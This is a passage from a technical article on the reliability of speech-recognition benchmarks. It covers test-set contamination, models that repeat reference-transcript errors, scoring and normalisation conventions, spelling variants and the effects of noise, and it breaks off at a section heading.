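A developer can fit a model to a benchmark without training on anything related to it, by using test scores to choose which version to publish. Suppose a team trains 20 equally good versions of a model, and chance makes their test scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. If the team publishes the version with the lowest WER, its score will on average be about 0.19 points lower than its true WER. That difference would be enough to change the order at the top of the Open ASR Leaderboard.

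Researchers had been tuning systems on the same two hours of Switchboard since 2000, and Saon and colleagues checked whether their own progress extended beyond that test set. They ran their models on four other sets of telephone calls that had been out of use for more than a decade. A series of improvements to one part of the system cut its WER on Switchboard from 8.0% to 7.2%, removing a tenth of the errors. The same changes removed 8% to 12% of the errors on the four old sets, so at least those gains were not specific to Switchboard.

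### Test sentences in language models

A recogniser built on an LLM may have been trained on the text of the test sentences before it processes any audio. The speakers in LibriSpeech read from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of old books, and many Common Voice sentences come from Wikipedia. LLM training data commonly includes both sources.

In *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025), Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues at Samsung searched the Pile, a public collection of text used to train several LLMs. They found the books behind 6,873 of the 11,126 utterances (62%) in LibriSpeech's development and test sets. For English Common Voice, they found 10,388 of 32,796 sentences (32%). The Common Voice figure is a minimum because they looked only for exact matches.

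They then tested whether this exposure matters. Existing LLMs trained on the Pile gave the leaked LibriSpeech sentences slightly higher probabilities than the others, but so did simple language models that had trained on neither group, because the leaked sentences were more predictable. To control for this, Tseng and colleagues trained pairs of LLMs from scratch for the same number of steps, and mixed 82 books containing LibriSpeech test sentences into the training text of one model in each pair.

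The models were compared by perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model assigns to each word. Lower perplexity means the model assigns the text a higher probability. In one pair of models, adding the books reduced the perplexity of the leaked sentences from 126.3 to 123.8. When the books appeared twice, the reduction grew to 4.7, compared with only 0.8 for other LibriSpeech sentences. Adding 82 different books from LibriSpeech's training set reduced the perplexity of the leaked sentences by 0.6, so most of the effect came from training on those particular sentences.

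Finally, the team attached a speech encoder to two of the larger LLMs, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained the connection between encoder and LLM on LibriSpeech's 960 hours. The table shows the WER, averaged over five training runs. "Leaked" sentences come from the 82 added books, and "contaminated" systems use the LLM that was trained on those books.

| LibriSpeech set | Leaked, uncontaminated (%) | Leaked, contaminated (%) | Other sentences, uncontaminated (%) | Other sentences, contaminated (%) |
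|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, clean | 3.59 | 3.77 | 3.28 | 2.77 |
| Development, other | 6.51 | 5.93 | 7.39 | 7.01 |
| Test, clean | 3.94 | 3.50 | 3.96 | 3.61 |
| Test, other | 6.85 | 6.97 | 6.88 | 6.89 |
| Mean | 5.22 | 5.04 | 5.38 | 5.07 |

The contaminated system does better by an average of 0.18 points on the leaked sentences and 0.31 on the others. Memorised text cannot explain an improvement that is larger on sentences the added books do not contain. Tseng and colleagues suggest that contamination shifted the probabilities too little to change which candidate transcript ranked first.

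Commercial systems might gain more, because the effect on perplexity was greatest in the largest model and increased with repetition. Meta's first Llama model, for example, trained on each Gutenberg book about twice. Tseng and colleagues also tested only leaked text, and training on the test recordings together with their transcripts could have a much larger effect.

### Repeating errors in the reference transcripts

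Some developers used to write a separate program for each benchmark to adjust their system's output to that benchmark's spelling and format. Public leaderboards ended this by applying one normaliser to every system's output, but a large model can learn to vary its own output between benchmarks. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 open models for this behaviour.

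All the researchers work at Hume AI, which sells voice models and runs a benchmark with private test data, so the company benefits from doubts about public tests. None of the 11 models is Hume's, and the company has published its code and the models' outputs for others to check.

The tests use passages where the audio does not support the exact words of the reference transcript. A system that is only good at transcription should not match the reference there. If it often does, it must be using something other than the sound of those words.

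The simplest such passages are mistakes in the reference. Lebryk and colleagues found many in VoxPopuli's transcripts by running four models with low phoneme error rates, meaning that their output stayed close to the recorded sounds. Where all four models' outputs differed from the reference in the same way, the team counted the reference as wrong. This gave 1,113 edits in 745 clips, or 40% of the clips, and affected about 3% of the reference words. The team checked a sample of the edits against a version of VoxPopuli cleaned by human annotators, who had made 93% of the sampled edits.

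One reference transcript has a speaker voting on "more than 1 amendments", although the number in the recording is one thousand six hundred. Lebryk and colleagues show on Hume's website that four of the 11 models output "1 amendments" or "one amendments", a phrase they probably did not get from the audio.

The table shows the share of errors in the reference transcripts that each model repeats. The last column uses European Parliament recordings from June 2026, after the developers had finished collecting training data for all 11 models. The team cut and transcribed these recordings using VoxPopuli's original procedure, which produced similar mistakes.

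| Model | VoxPopuli, errors found by the four models (%) | VoxPopuli, errors found by people (%) | New parliamentary recordings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30 | 52 | 12 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 23 | 41 | 15 |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.1 2B | 21 | 42 | 12 |
| Higgs Audio v3 8B | 21 | 39 | 17 |
| Microsoft Phi-4 Multimodal | 19 | 38 | 19 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 18 | 38 | 12 |
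| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 9 | 19 | 9 |
| Moonshine Streaming | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Voxtral Mini 3B | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| Whisper large v3 | 2 | 8 | 7 |

The six models that repeat 18% to 30% of the errors have the six best VoxPopuli scores, between 5.4% and 5.8% WER. The other five have a WER of 6.5% or more and repeat at most 10% of the errors.

Four of those five, all except Whisper, formed the panel that found the errors. The team scored each of them only on errors that the other three had flagged, since otherwise its rate would automatically have been zero. Even so, models picked for disagreeing with the reference might look good on a test made from their disagreements. That concern does not apply to the errors found by people, and the same six models still lead on those by a wide margin. The rates are higher on those errors, perhaps because the human annotators also corrected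 many formatting differences that the panel had missed.

The gap between the two groups shrinks from 17 percentage points on VoxPopuli to 4 on the new recordings. The six high scorers repeat 22% of the errors on VoxPopuli and 14.5% on the new audio, while the average for the others rises from 5% to 11%. Most of the high scorers' extra repetition is therefore specific to the old recordings and does not extend to parliamentary speech in general. Phi-4 is an exception, with the same rate on both. The rise in the other group may mean that the errors flagged in the new audio are less clear-cut, since no human annotators had checked them.

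### Restoring silenced numbers

The second test creates a mismatch in places where the reference is correct. Lebryk and colleagues used an alignment program to locate a number in the recording, silenced it with a 120-millisecond margin, and ran the model on the result. They also silenced every other mention of that number in the clip. They excluded the word "one" from the test, which is easy to guess.

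On LibriSpeech, the strongest models restored the exact number in 30% to 40% of cases. Rates were lower on VoxPopuli. When VoxPopuli clips were matched with new parliamentary recordings, Cohere's model restored 18.5% of the numbers on VoxPopuli and 7.4% on the new audio. The next highest rate on VoxPopuli was 8.3%, from Whisper, which hardly ever repeats a reference error. The raw count of restored numbers on VoxPopuli is therefore suspicious only for Cohere's model.

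Some numbers are guessable from the words around them. To allow for this, the team calculated what they call the audio lift:

audio lift = [log p(number | recording) − log p(number | silence)] / number of characters

Here p is the probability a model assigns to the exact number, given the neighbouring words in the transcript. "Recording" is the clip with only the number silenced, and "silence" is the same clip with all the sound removed. A positive lift means the rest of the audio made the number more likely. Cohere's model had a mean lift of 1.52 on VoxPopuli. For a four-digit year, a lift of that size would make the correct digits about 440 times as likely as they were with silence.

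A model can also get a positive lift without having been fitted to the test set, by using the words after the gap. To test for this, the team had a speech synthesiser read the same sentences in a generic voice and silenced the same numbers. The later words were unchanged, but the lift fell from 1.52 to 0.54 for Cohere's model and from 1.22 to 0.77 for Canary. Whisper's rose from 0.70 to 1.01, so synthetic speech does not always make the task harder. Something in the sound of the VoxPopuli recordings, other than the words, was helping Cohere's model and Canary find the missing numbers. For Canary, though, more than half of the lift remained with the generic voice.

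Cohere's model restored 27% of the 92 VoxPopuli numbers, but 36% of the 62 that were hardest to guess from the text. Canary's share rose from 14% to 24%. If the models were only making good guesses, they should have done best on the predictable numbers.

### Matching each dataset's spelling

The third test uses words with two spellings that sound the same, such as "Mr" in VoxPopuli and "Mister" in LibriSpeech. Lebryk and colleagues measured how often a model matched each dataset's spelling and used the lower share as its switch rate. A model that writes "Mr" for 95% of the VoxPopuli cases and "Mister" for 90% of the LibriSpeech cases has a switch rate of 90%. A model that always writes "Mr" never matches LibriSpeech, so its rate is zero. Choosing at random gives at most 50%.

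Six of the 11 models were clearly above 50%, and some came close to 90%. Eight were above 50% on a subtler choice within LibriSpeech, where some references have the old spelling "any one" and others have "anyone". Six models wrote "any one" for a clip whose reference has that spelling, but only two wrote it for a clip whose reference has "anyone".

These results are easier to excuse than a repeated mistake, because both spellings are correct. With "any one", an old-fashioned sentence may also prompt the old-fashioned spelling. Switching between "Mr" and "Mister" is better evidence that a model can tell datasets apart, but it doesn't improve the score if the normaliser turns both into the same word.

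### Turning the habit on and off

VoxPopuli's reference transcripts often omit the "thank you" that members of the Parliament say to greet the president. In a set of clips that open with this greeting, five of the six high-scoring models never transcribed it, and Higgs Audio transcribed it in 6% of cases. When the researchers cut the recordings down to the greeting alone, the six models transcribed it in 67% to 100% of cases. Granite and Phi-4 also included it in 39% and 61% of their outputs when instructed to translate the speech into Spanish. The models could recognise the words, but something in the longer recordings led them to omit them.

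Lebryk and colleagues tested the same sentences in different synthetic voices. In one example, six models left out a "thank you" when transcribing the original recording. Five still left it out when a copy of the speaker's voice read the sentence, but only Phi-4 did so with the voice of a member recorded in 2026. With a generic voice, all 11 models transcribed the phrase. Across the whole set of errors, copies of voices from the VoxPopuli test had much the same effect as the real recordings, while many of the models made the errors less often with generic voices.

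The next table shows how often the six models repeated the reference errors in their original setting and after each of three changes: shortening the clip to a brief window around the error, adding eight seconds of ordinary conversation at the end, or altering the model's internal calculations.

| Model | Whole clip (%) | Short window (%) | Conversation added (%) | Internal signal removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
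| Cohere Transcribe | 30 | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| Canary Qwen 2.5B | 23 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Granite Speech 4.1 2B | 21 | 12 | 20 | 14 |
| Higgs Audio v3 8B | 21 | 12 | 3 | – |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19 | 9 | 5 | 20 |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 18 | 8 | 6 | 1 |

Adding conversation stopped five of the six models from repeating most of the errors, even though it left the disputed words unchanged. Adding VoxPopuli audio did not have this effect, and could even make the models repeat the errors again. The researchers took sentences read in the voices of new parliamentary speakers, which the models had transcribed correctly, and appended eight seconds from VoxPopuli. Compared with appending conversation, this raised the share of repeated errors by 4 to 10 points for every high scorer except Granite.

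For the last column, Lebryk and colleagues recorded the numbers that the encoder produces for 22 new parliamentary clips, once with VoxPopuli audio appended and once with an unrelated audiobook appended. The average difference between the two sets of numbers is a pattern that marks audio as resembling VoxPopuli. Removing this pattern from a single layer of the encoder almost stopped Cohere's model, Canary and Parakeet from repeating errors. Adding it to clips in a generic voice raised Canary's rate from 1% to 10.5% and that of Cohere's model from 2% to 7%. A random pattern of the same strength changed nothing. The method failed on Phi-4 and garbled the output of Higgs Audio.

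Moderate background noise also reduced this behavior in some models. Canary's rate fell from 22% to 3% and Parakeet's from 17% to 4%, but Cohere's model stayed at 29%. When researchers make a new test set by adding noise to LibriSpeech or VoxPopuli, a model may therefore still respond to it as it does to the original benchmark.

### Where the habit comes from

These experiments tested finished models, so they do not show how training produced the behaviour. Hume's earlier report on the same tests, *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), interpreted the repeated errors and restored numbers as signs that models had memorised benchmark audio. The August paper is more careful and leaves open whether the cause is leaked test data, memorisation or the selection of models by their benchmark scores.

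The later caution seems right. The voice-copying experiments used the voice of a different test speaker from the one in the original clip, so the models cannot have been recognising a particular recording. They may have memorised the transcript and reproduced it whenever the audio sounded like VoxPopuli. But a model could also learn a rule such as "leave out the opening thank-you" from the training split, without memorising any test items. A restored number or a phrase like "more than 1 amendments" is harder to explain by a general rule.

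Speaker overlap between the training and test sets, the problem in Switchboard, does not seem to be the cause here. In the version of VoxPopuli that Hugging Face hosts, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training split, but the six high scorers repeated a smaller share of the errors for those speakers (22%) than for the rest (26%).

The amount of training data may play a part. Most of the six trained on less than a million hours of audio, while Qwen3-ASR, which repeats 9% of the errors, trained on 40 million. A benchmark's training split makes up a larger share of a smaller collection, so it could influence the model more. This is still a guess, because there are only 11 models and they differ in many other ways. Lebryk and colleagues ask developers to publish more about their training data.

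### What it is worth in word error rate

Lebryk and colleagues do not calculate how much repeating reference errors lowers a model's WER, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Flagged errors affect about 3% of VoxPopuli's reference words. If a correct transcription is counted as one error for each of those words, Cohere's model lowers its WER by about 0.9 points by repeating the errors in 30% of them, and Whisper lowers its WER by less than 0.1. On average, the reduction is about 0.5 points larger for the six high scorers than for the other five models. That is a large part of the 0.7 points separating the worst of the six from the best of the other five, so some of the high scorers' lead on VoxPopuli probably does not come from better transcription.

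This doesn't show that the six models are worse on other audio. Their tendency to repeat the benchmark's errors mostly disappears outside it, and a model with that tendency can still be the best choice for a call centre. A low repetition rate doesn't guarantee robustness either. Kimi-Audio repeats only 3% of VoxPopuli's errors, but it did badly on Alibaba's home recordings.

VoxPopuli is one of seven or eight sets in the Open ASR Leaderboard's average, so an advantage of 0.9 points there improves the average by little more than 0.1. Similar advantages on LibriSpeech and the other sets could add to that. A few tenths of a point would reorder the top of the leaderboard, but that is much smaller than the gap in Alibaba's comparison, where every system's error rate was at least 4.8 points higher on the private sets than on the open ones.

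## Faulty reference transcripts and scoring rules

A system that transcribed VoxPopuli perfectly would still have a WER of about 3%, because Lebryk and colleagues found mistakes in about that share of the reference words. Let e be a system's real error rate, r the share of reference words that are wrong, and q the share of those mistakes that the system repeats. If the rates are low and the system's own errors mostly fall on other words, then:

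measured WER ≈ e + r · (1 − q)

Suppose 3% of the words in the reference transcripts are wrong. A system with a real error rate of 4% that never repeats a reference mistake gets a measured word error rate (WER) of 7%. For a system with a real error rate of 4.5% that repeats 30% of the reference mistakes, only the other 70% count as errors, so its measured WER is 4.5% + 2.1% = 6.6%. It ranks higher although it is worse. Even if no system repeats any mistakes, the reference errors make good systems look more alike than they are. Real error rates of 1% and 2% become 4% and 5%, so a system that makes twice as many errors as another appears to make only 25% more.

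Outright mistakes are only part of the problem. Transcription conventions and scoring rules can move error rates just as far.

### Rescoring Switchboard

Scoring can greatly affect error rates on Switchboard, the telephone benchmark behind the claims of human parity. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, rescored six recognisers after a professional linguist had corrected the reference transcripts. The linguist could consult transcripts from four human transcription services but not the output of any recogniser, so the corrections were not biased towards the systems under test.

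Most of the corrections reversed changes made by a script in the official software, which had expanded every contraction in the reference, turning "I'm" into "I am". The linguist restored the form that each speaker had used. The scoring rules also expanded contractions in the systems' output, so a single misheard "I'm" could count as two errors. Faria and colleagues also relaxed several rules, and the table shows the WER of four of the systems after each group of changes.

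| Scoring | Amazon (%) | Microsoft (%) | Google (%) | IBM research system (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts and rules | 8.25 | 8.62 | 11.10 | 4.63 |
| Later official rules | 8.05 | 7.95 | 10.86 | 4.39 |
| Corrected transcripts | 5.65 | 6.08 | 8.65 | 2.72 |
| Contractions count once, hesitations ignored | 5.28 | 5.30 | 8.41 | 2.45 |
| "Uh-huh" and similar sounds ignored | 5.08 | 4.54 | 7.55 | 2.37 |
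| Small timing differences ignored | 5.01 | 4.50 | 6.42 | 2.30 |

Correcting the reference transcripts and applying more lenient scoring rules halved IBM's error rate, although its system's output had not changed, and moved Microsoft ahead of Amazon. The corrected transcripts account for most of IBM's improvement but less than half of Google's. Most of the rest of Google's improvement came from the more lenient rules. Google's service omits "uh-huh" by design, and the official rules had counted each omission as an error.

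Like other research systems, IBM's received recordings that people had already cut into utterances. When Faria and colleagues gave Google's service recordings cut this way, its WER fell from 6.42% to 5.09%.

### Corrected transcripts for VoxPopuli and Earnings22

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, found similar problems in newer benchmarks. Its first speech index, from September 2025, used VoxPopuli, Earnings22 and the AMI meetings. For the second version, described in *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), its staff checked 628 VoxPopuli clips and six earnings calls by hand, about two hours of audio from each source.

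They restored missing words, such as the opening "thank you" in parliamentary speeches, and corrected misheard ones, such as "third counties" for "third countries". They kept genuine repetitions ("the the") and speakers' grammatical mistakes, but left out broken-off fragments like the "evac-" in "evac- evacuate", because there is no single right way to write them. They dropped AMI because its transcripts had so many errors that correcting them would have required many judgement calls.

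Correcting the VoxPopuli transcripts lowered the average WER by 3.5 percentage points, close to the 3% that Lebryk and colleagues had estimated. WER fell by 5.4 points for Rev AI, 5.2 for Deepgram's Nova-3 and 5.1 for Whisper large v3, but rose by 1.4 for Google's Chirp 2. The corrections alone therefore improved Rev AI's WER by 6.8 points relative to Chirp 2's. Chirp 2 may have learned some of the old transcripts' patterns, or it may tidy up what people say. Whisper's large improvement makes sense because it hardly ever repeats VoxPopuli's mistakes.

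Scores on the earnings calls changed even more. The average WER fell by 5.6 points, and no system did worse. NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 improved by 7.4 points to 4.9%, so its WER on the original transcripts must have been about 12.3%, and about 60% of its apparent errors were in the references. It came third on the corrected calls, behind ElevenLabs Scribe v2 (4.1%) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (4.4%), although differences this small mean little with only six calls.

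The two corrected sets each make up a quarter of the new index. The other half is AA-AgentTalk, a private set of 469 recordings in which people read out requests to voice agents, customer-service lines and similar services. Scribe v2 leads the index with a weighted average of about 2.3%, based on 1.6% on AA-AgentTalk and 4.1% and 1.8% on the corrected sets. Gemini 3 Pro follows with 2.9% and Mistral's Voxtral Small with 3.0%.

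Scribe v2's lowest error rate, 1.6%, is on the private recordings. They are scripted, and people made about 70% of them in quiet rooms.

### Scores from different transcripts

Once someone corrects a benchmark, new scores are no longer comparable with old ones. For example, the *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* gives a character error rate of 4.31% for Alibaba's model on WenetSpeech, a Mandarin benchmark. After a public discussion of WenetSpeech transcripts that did not match their audio, Alibaba's researchers used corrected transcripts for the web part of the test, so this score is not comparable with scores based on the original transcripts.

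One table compares this figure with results that other developers had published. Qwen-Audio comes first, 0.36 points ahead of Step-Audio 2 (4.67%). For another table, the researchers ran the competing systems themselves and scored every system on the corrected transcripts. There Qwen-Audio comes third, behind Alibaba's own Fun-ASR-Flash (3.83%) and a Tencent system (4.16%).

The tables include different competitors, so they do not contradict each other. But the lead over Step-Audio 2 could come entirely from the corrections, because neither table has a score for Qwen-Audio on the original transcripts. The researchers advise caution when comparing their results with published ones, especially on WenetSpeech, because the transcripts, preprocessing and scoring rules may differ. Buyers who compare error rates from several developers' announcements have the same problem, and those announcements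 usually don't include the warning.

### One utterance under two conventions

Transcripts can also differ when nobody has made a mistake. *Preference-ASR* (Koluguri, Meister and colleagues, 2026) describes conflicting transcription conventions across seven popular English test sets. LibriSpeech spells numbers out, SPGISpeech uses digits, and Earnings22 does both. AMI keeps "um" and "you know", while SPGISpeech removes them. GigaSpeech includes recordings of several people talking but transcribes only one of them.

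Suppose someone says "um we we sold twenty five percent more units in june". One company wants every word on record, so its reference transcript has all 11 words. Another wants readable notes, so its reference is the seven-word "we sold 25% more units in june". System A produces clean text and system B writes down everything, and neither mishears a word.

| Output | WER, verbatim reference | WER, clean reference |
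|---|---|---|
| A: "we sold 25% more units in june" | 45.5% | 0% |
| B: "um we we sold twenty five percent more units in june" | 0% | 71.4% |

Compared with the verbatim reference, system A omits "um" and one "we". It also writes "25%" for three words, which counts as one substitution and two deletions. That makes five errors in 11 words. System B has the same five differences from the clean reference, but that reference has only seven words, so system B's error rate is higher.

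A normaliser that removes "um" and writes all numbers the same way eliminates most of this. It usually leaves the repeated "we", since a simple rule cannot separate stumbles from deliberate repetition such as "very very good". System A would then have a WER of 12.5% against the verbatim reference, and system B 14.3% against the clean one. Both are still higher than the leading systems' average WERs on the Open ASR Leaderboard.

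The effect is largest for people whose speech contains many repetitions. In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) tested 11 models on 3,430 recordings of people who stutter, with one reference for the words they produced and another for the message they intended. An NVIDIA model that predicts text from each moment of sound, without using the words it has already written, had the lowest WER on the verbatim references (17.2%) but came fifth on the intended message (27.4%). NVIDIA's Canary 1B v2, which does use the words it has already written, had the lowest WER on the intended message (13.9%) but 22.0% on the verbatim references. A speech therapist who needs a record of the repetitions would want the first model, while someone dictating a letter would want Canary.

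Scoring faults can change how systems rank when they follow regular conventions, because a model can learn those conventions. Random faults would penalise all systems about equally and rarely affect the order. In *asr_eval*, Sedukhin and Kostin (2026) fine-tuned a medium-sized Whisper model on Russian voice messages and tested it at intervals. After 800 training steps, its WER had fallen by about 3 points on the dataset's own transcripts, whichever normaliser they used. They had also retranscribed 500 of the test recordings, allowing several correct spellings and skipping unclear speech. On these new transcripts, the WER had not fallen at all. The model had apparently learned the dataset's transcription conventions, including its spelling of a common swear word, and a developer who looked only at the original transcripts would have counted that as progress.

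### What normalisers erase and what they miss

Whoever writes a normaliser has to decide which differences matter, and users may disagree with those choices. Hugging Face bases the Open ASR Leaderboard's normaliser on Whisper's, which removes capitalisation and punctuation. A broadcaster that needs finished subtitles therefore cannot tell from the leaderboard which system will leave its editors the least work.

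Koluguri and colleagues built Preference-ASR to measure such differences. They started with 3,545 recordings from the seven test sets, whose transcripts people had checked and corrected. A language model sorted the recordings by what they could test and wrote an instruction and a matching reference for each, which people then verified. The result was 3,210 items with instructions:

- 1,582 on capital letters and punctuation
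- 680 on names, with a list of names that might occur in the recording
- 539 on keeping or removing hesitations, repetitions and false starts
- 409 on writing numbers, symbols and web addresses as words or in written form

The other 335 recordings have no special instruction. For each item, the scorer skips any normalisation step that would hide the requested format. For example, if the instruction specifies "22nd", the scorer does not convert it to "twenty second".

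The table shows the WER on the items about capital letters and punctuation when the models received only a general request to transcribe. Both columns give scores for the same output.

| Model | Standard normaliser (%) | Preference-aware normaliser (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 3.32 | 10.01 |
| Canary Qwen 2.5B | 3.59 | 10.08 |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 3.75 | 9.40 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 3.93 | 5.88 |

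Phi-4 goes from last to first, but the prompt had not yet told the models which format to use, so this result does not mean that Phi-4 follows instructions well. When the prompt specified a format, Phi-4's WER rose to 27.2%, while Qwen3-Omni's barely changed. Instructions helped Qwen3-Omni with numbers and hesitations, but when the prompt listed possible names, its WER on those items rose from 4.8% to 12.7% because it inserted names nobody had said.

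Some of the NVIDIA team's conclusions are too strong. When asked for a particular number format, Qwen3-Omni had a WER of 9.8%, compared with 11.3% for Canary. Koluguri and colleagues call this gap "entirely invisible" under standard scoring, but the WERs under standard scoring are 5.3% and 6.4%, so most of the gap was already visible.

Their explanation of another result is also doubtful. On the items about hesitations, Phi-4 had a WER of 50% with the general prompt and 10% with specific instructions. They attribute the difference to the model's habit of removing hesitations. But the standard normaliser ignores "um" anyway, and hesitations could hardly make up half of the words, so something else probably went wrong. Whatever the cause, the wording of a prompt can affect a score far more than the choice of normaliser.

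Normalisers also miss harmless differences, especially in speech that companies handle. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* lists many new rules that the company had to write after adding its voice-agent recordings. Whisper's normaliser could treat "7:00pm" and "7pm" as different, or "1405 553 272" and "1405553272". Artificial Analysis extended the rules again in April and May 2026 to cover claim numbers, spelled-out names, software versions and file names. Scores from February and June are therefore not strictly comparable, even for the same model on the same audio.

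Every new rule can introduce faults. If a speaker repeats "twelve million", a rule that combines number words could turn "twelve million twelve million" into 24 million, and Artificial Analysis added a safeguard against this. A rule that is too lenient about symbols might accept "50" for "$50". A company that scores its own calls with an off-the-shelf normaliser has none of these repairs, so its results will make the recognition look worse than it is.

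### Accepting several correct spellings

In languages without fixed spelling conventions, no normaliser can remove all the differences. Sedukhin and Kostin estimate that 1% to 2% of words in clear speech have more than one acceptable form. The problem is much bigger for many Indian languages, because writers spell English loanwords in several ways and may join or separate parts of a word.

*Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages* (Bhogale, Javed and colleagues, 2026) measured how much competent people's transcripts of the same recordings differ. Experienced transcribers corrected a model's output in 22 languages, keeping any spelling they considered valid. The corrected texts differed from the original human transcripts by an average word error rate (WER) of 20.4%. Some of that difference came from mistakes in the originals and from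 speech that was open to more than one interpretation, but much of it came from spelling.

The team's remedy, orthographically informed WER, compares the output with a set of acceptable forms instead of a single text:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the whole transcript and proposes alternatives for each word or group of words, following a list of the kinds of variation that linguists have identified.
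2. A native speaker removes wrong alternatives and adds missing ones.
3. The scoring program lines up the system's output with the reference and may use any accepted form at each position. It chooses the combination that gives the fewest errors.

A reference transcript might read "download the passbook from the blue catalogue", with "pass book" and "catalog" as accepted alternatives. If a system writes "download the pass book from the blue catalog", ordinary scoring counts three errors against the seven-word reference, an error rate of 42.9%. The new method counts none, but it would still count an error if the system wrote "green" instead of "blue".

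The change lowered the average error rate by 6.3 points for the team's best model, a version of NVIDIA's Canary that they had trained further on Indian languages. Canary's lead over Gemini shrank from 18.1 to 11.5 points, so spelling had accounted for over a third of the original lead. In Tamil, a system from the Indian company Sarvam AI went from 0.3 points ahead of Gemini to 2 points behind. One of the researchers works at Sarvam, but this reversal did not favour the company.

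The method depends on the quality of the alternatives, because adding one can remove errors from a system's score but never add any. Every wrong alternative left in the list therefore makes some system look better than it is. Bhogale and colleagues concluded that uncorrected lists from the language model are a reliable substitute for lists corrected by people, because the two gave closely related scores for individual utterances, with an R² of 0.89. However, a high R² only means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together. The uncorrected lists could still result in fewer counted errors throughout.

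The risk is greater in *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026), a mostly private benchmark of telephone conversations in 15 languages. Gemini 3 Flash had the outputs of all the tested systems when it proposed alternatives, and it then pruned its own list. Words missing from the list became candidates for inclusion if at least four of the eight best systems agreed on them. Human reviewers examined the candidates whose meaning clearly differed from the reference and added those they judged ambiguous. If four systems transcribed a quiet sound that the human transcribers had left out, it became an optional word.

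When recognisers agree on wording that differs from the transcript, the transcript is often wrong, but systems trained on similar data can also make the same mistake. Gemini also helped to decide which answers were acceptable in a test that included two Gemini models. Any advantage this gave them was not enough to put them first overall, as a Sarvam model had the lowest error rate in most of the languages.

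In *Vimarsha*, Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the risk of invented spellings by taking candidate spellings only from the outputs of several strong recognisers. They employed 133 people to check the candidates, and a second person verified each final list. This keeps out forms that no system would write, but a new recogniser may use a valid spelling that none of the earlier ones produced, which would be wrongly counted as an error.

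One way to check whether a reference transcript favours the systems that helped produce it is to remove each system's influence in turn. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a comparison of 11 dictation systems, drafted a reference from passages on which the systems agreed. It then rebuilt the reference 11 times, each time leaving out one system and keeping only the changes that the other ten would still have proposed. No system's WER rose by more than 0.3 points, so each had gained very little from its own contribution. The check cannot detect mistakes that most of the systems share.

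### Which way the faults move the gap

Some of these faults raise measured error rates and others lower them, so they can widen or narrow the apparent gap between public and private results. The table shows the effect of each fault.

| Fault | Public error rate | Private error rate | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference mistakes that the system does not repeat | Too high | Too high | Depends on which transcripts are worse |
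| Reference mistakes or conventions that the model has learned | Too low | Unaffected | Too wide |
| People have cut the public recordings into utterances, but not the private ones | Too low | Unaffected | Too wide |
| Normaliser lacks rules for the company's numbers and codes | Unaffected | Too high | Too wide |
| Company wants clean text from a verbatim system, or the reverse | Unaffected | Too high, if the format does not matter to users | Too wide |
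| Normaliser ignores formatting that users need | Too low | Too low | Little change, but both results flatter the system |
| List of alternatives accepts real errors | Too low, if used there | Too low, if used there | Depends on which test uses it |

Most of the faults exaggerate the gap, but mistakes in public transcripts can hide part of it. Suppose Parakeet has a WER of 15% on a company's calls. That is 2.7 points higher than its 12.3% on the original Earnings22 transcripts, but 10.1 points higher than its 4.9% on the corrected ones. If the company's own transcripts are as faulty as the original Earnings22 ones, correcting them too would bring the gap back to about 2.7 points.

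## Noise, distance and telephone audio

Recognisers make more errors on poor recordings, even when the transcripts are correct and the scoring rules are suitable. In most public benchmarks, people speak close to a microphone, often in a quiet room, whereas customers talk to a smart speaker across a kitchen or ring a call centre from the street.

### What happens to the sound

The harm done by background noise depends on how loud it is relative to the speech. The usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels (dB):

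SNR = 10 · log₁₀(energy of the speech / energy of the noise)

At 20 dB the speech has 100 times the energy of the noise, at 10 dB ten times, and at 0 dB the same amount. Vowels carry most of the energy in speech, so rising noise first covers the quiet consonants, such as those that distinguish "fin" from "tin". The recogniser then has to choose between the words mainly by context.

In a room, speech reaches the microphone directly and then again as reflections from the walls and furniture. These reflections, called reverberation, last a few tenths of a second, so the end of one speech sound overlaps the next. The standard measure of reverberation is RT60, the time a sound takes to fade by 60 dB. In *FFASR*, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) measured an RT60 of about 0.3 seconds in an office with absorbent panels, 0.6 with ordinary furniture and 0.9 with bare brick walls.

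A distant microphone picks up more background noise and reflected sound relative to the direct speech. Each doubling of the distance weakens the direct sound by about 6 dB, while the reflections and noise stay roughly as loud as before. Moving a microphone from half a metre to four metres from the speaker therefore weakens the direct sound by about 18 dB. *Treble10* (2025), which presents a set of simulated rooms, notes that sound also bends around furniture on its way to the microphone.

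Traditional telephone systems sample sound 8,000 times a second, so they can't represent frequencies above 4,000 Hz. Much of the energy in "s" and "f" lies above that limit, which is one reason people spell out names over the phone. The call also passes through a codec, a program that encodes the sound for transmission. G.711, used for landlines and many internet calls, leaves the remaining sound fairly intact, whereas the older mobile codec GSM compresses it much more.

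Clipping happens when the input is too loud for the recording device. It flattens the peaks of the sound wave, which adds harsh overtones.

### The same distortions on reading and conversation

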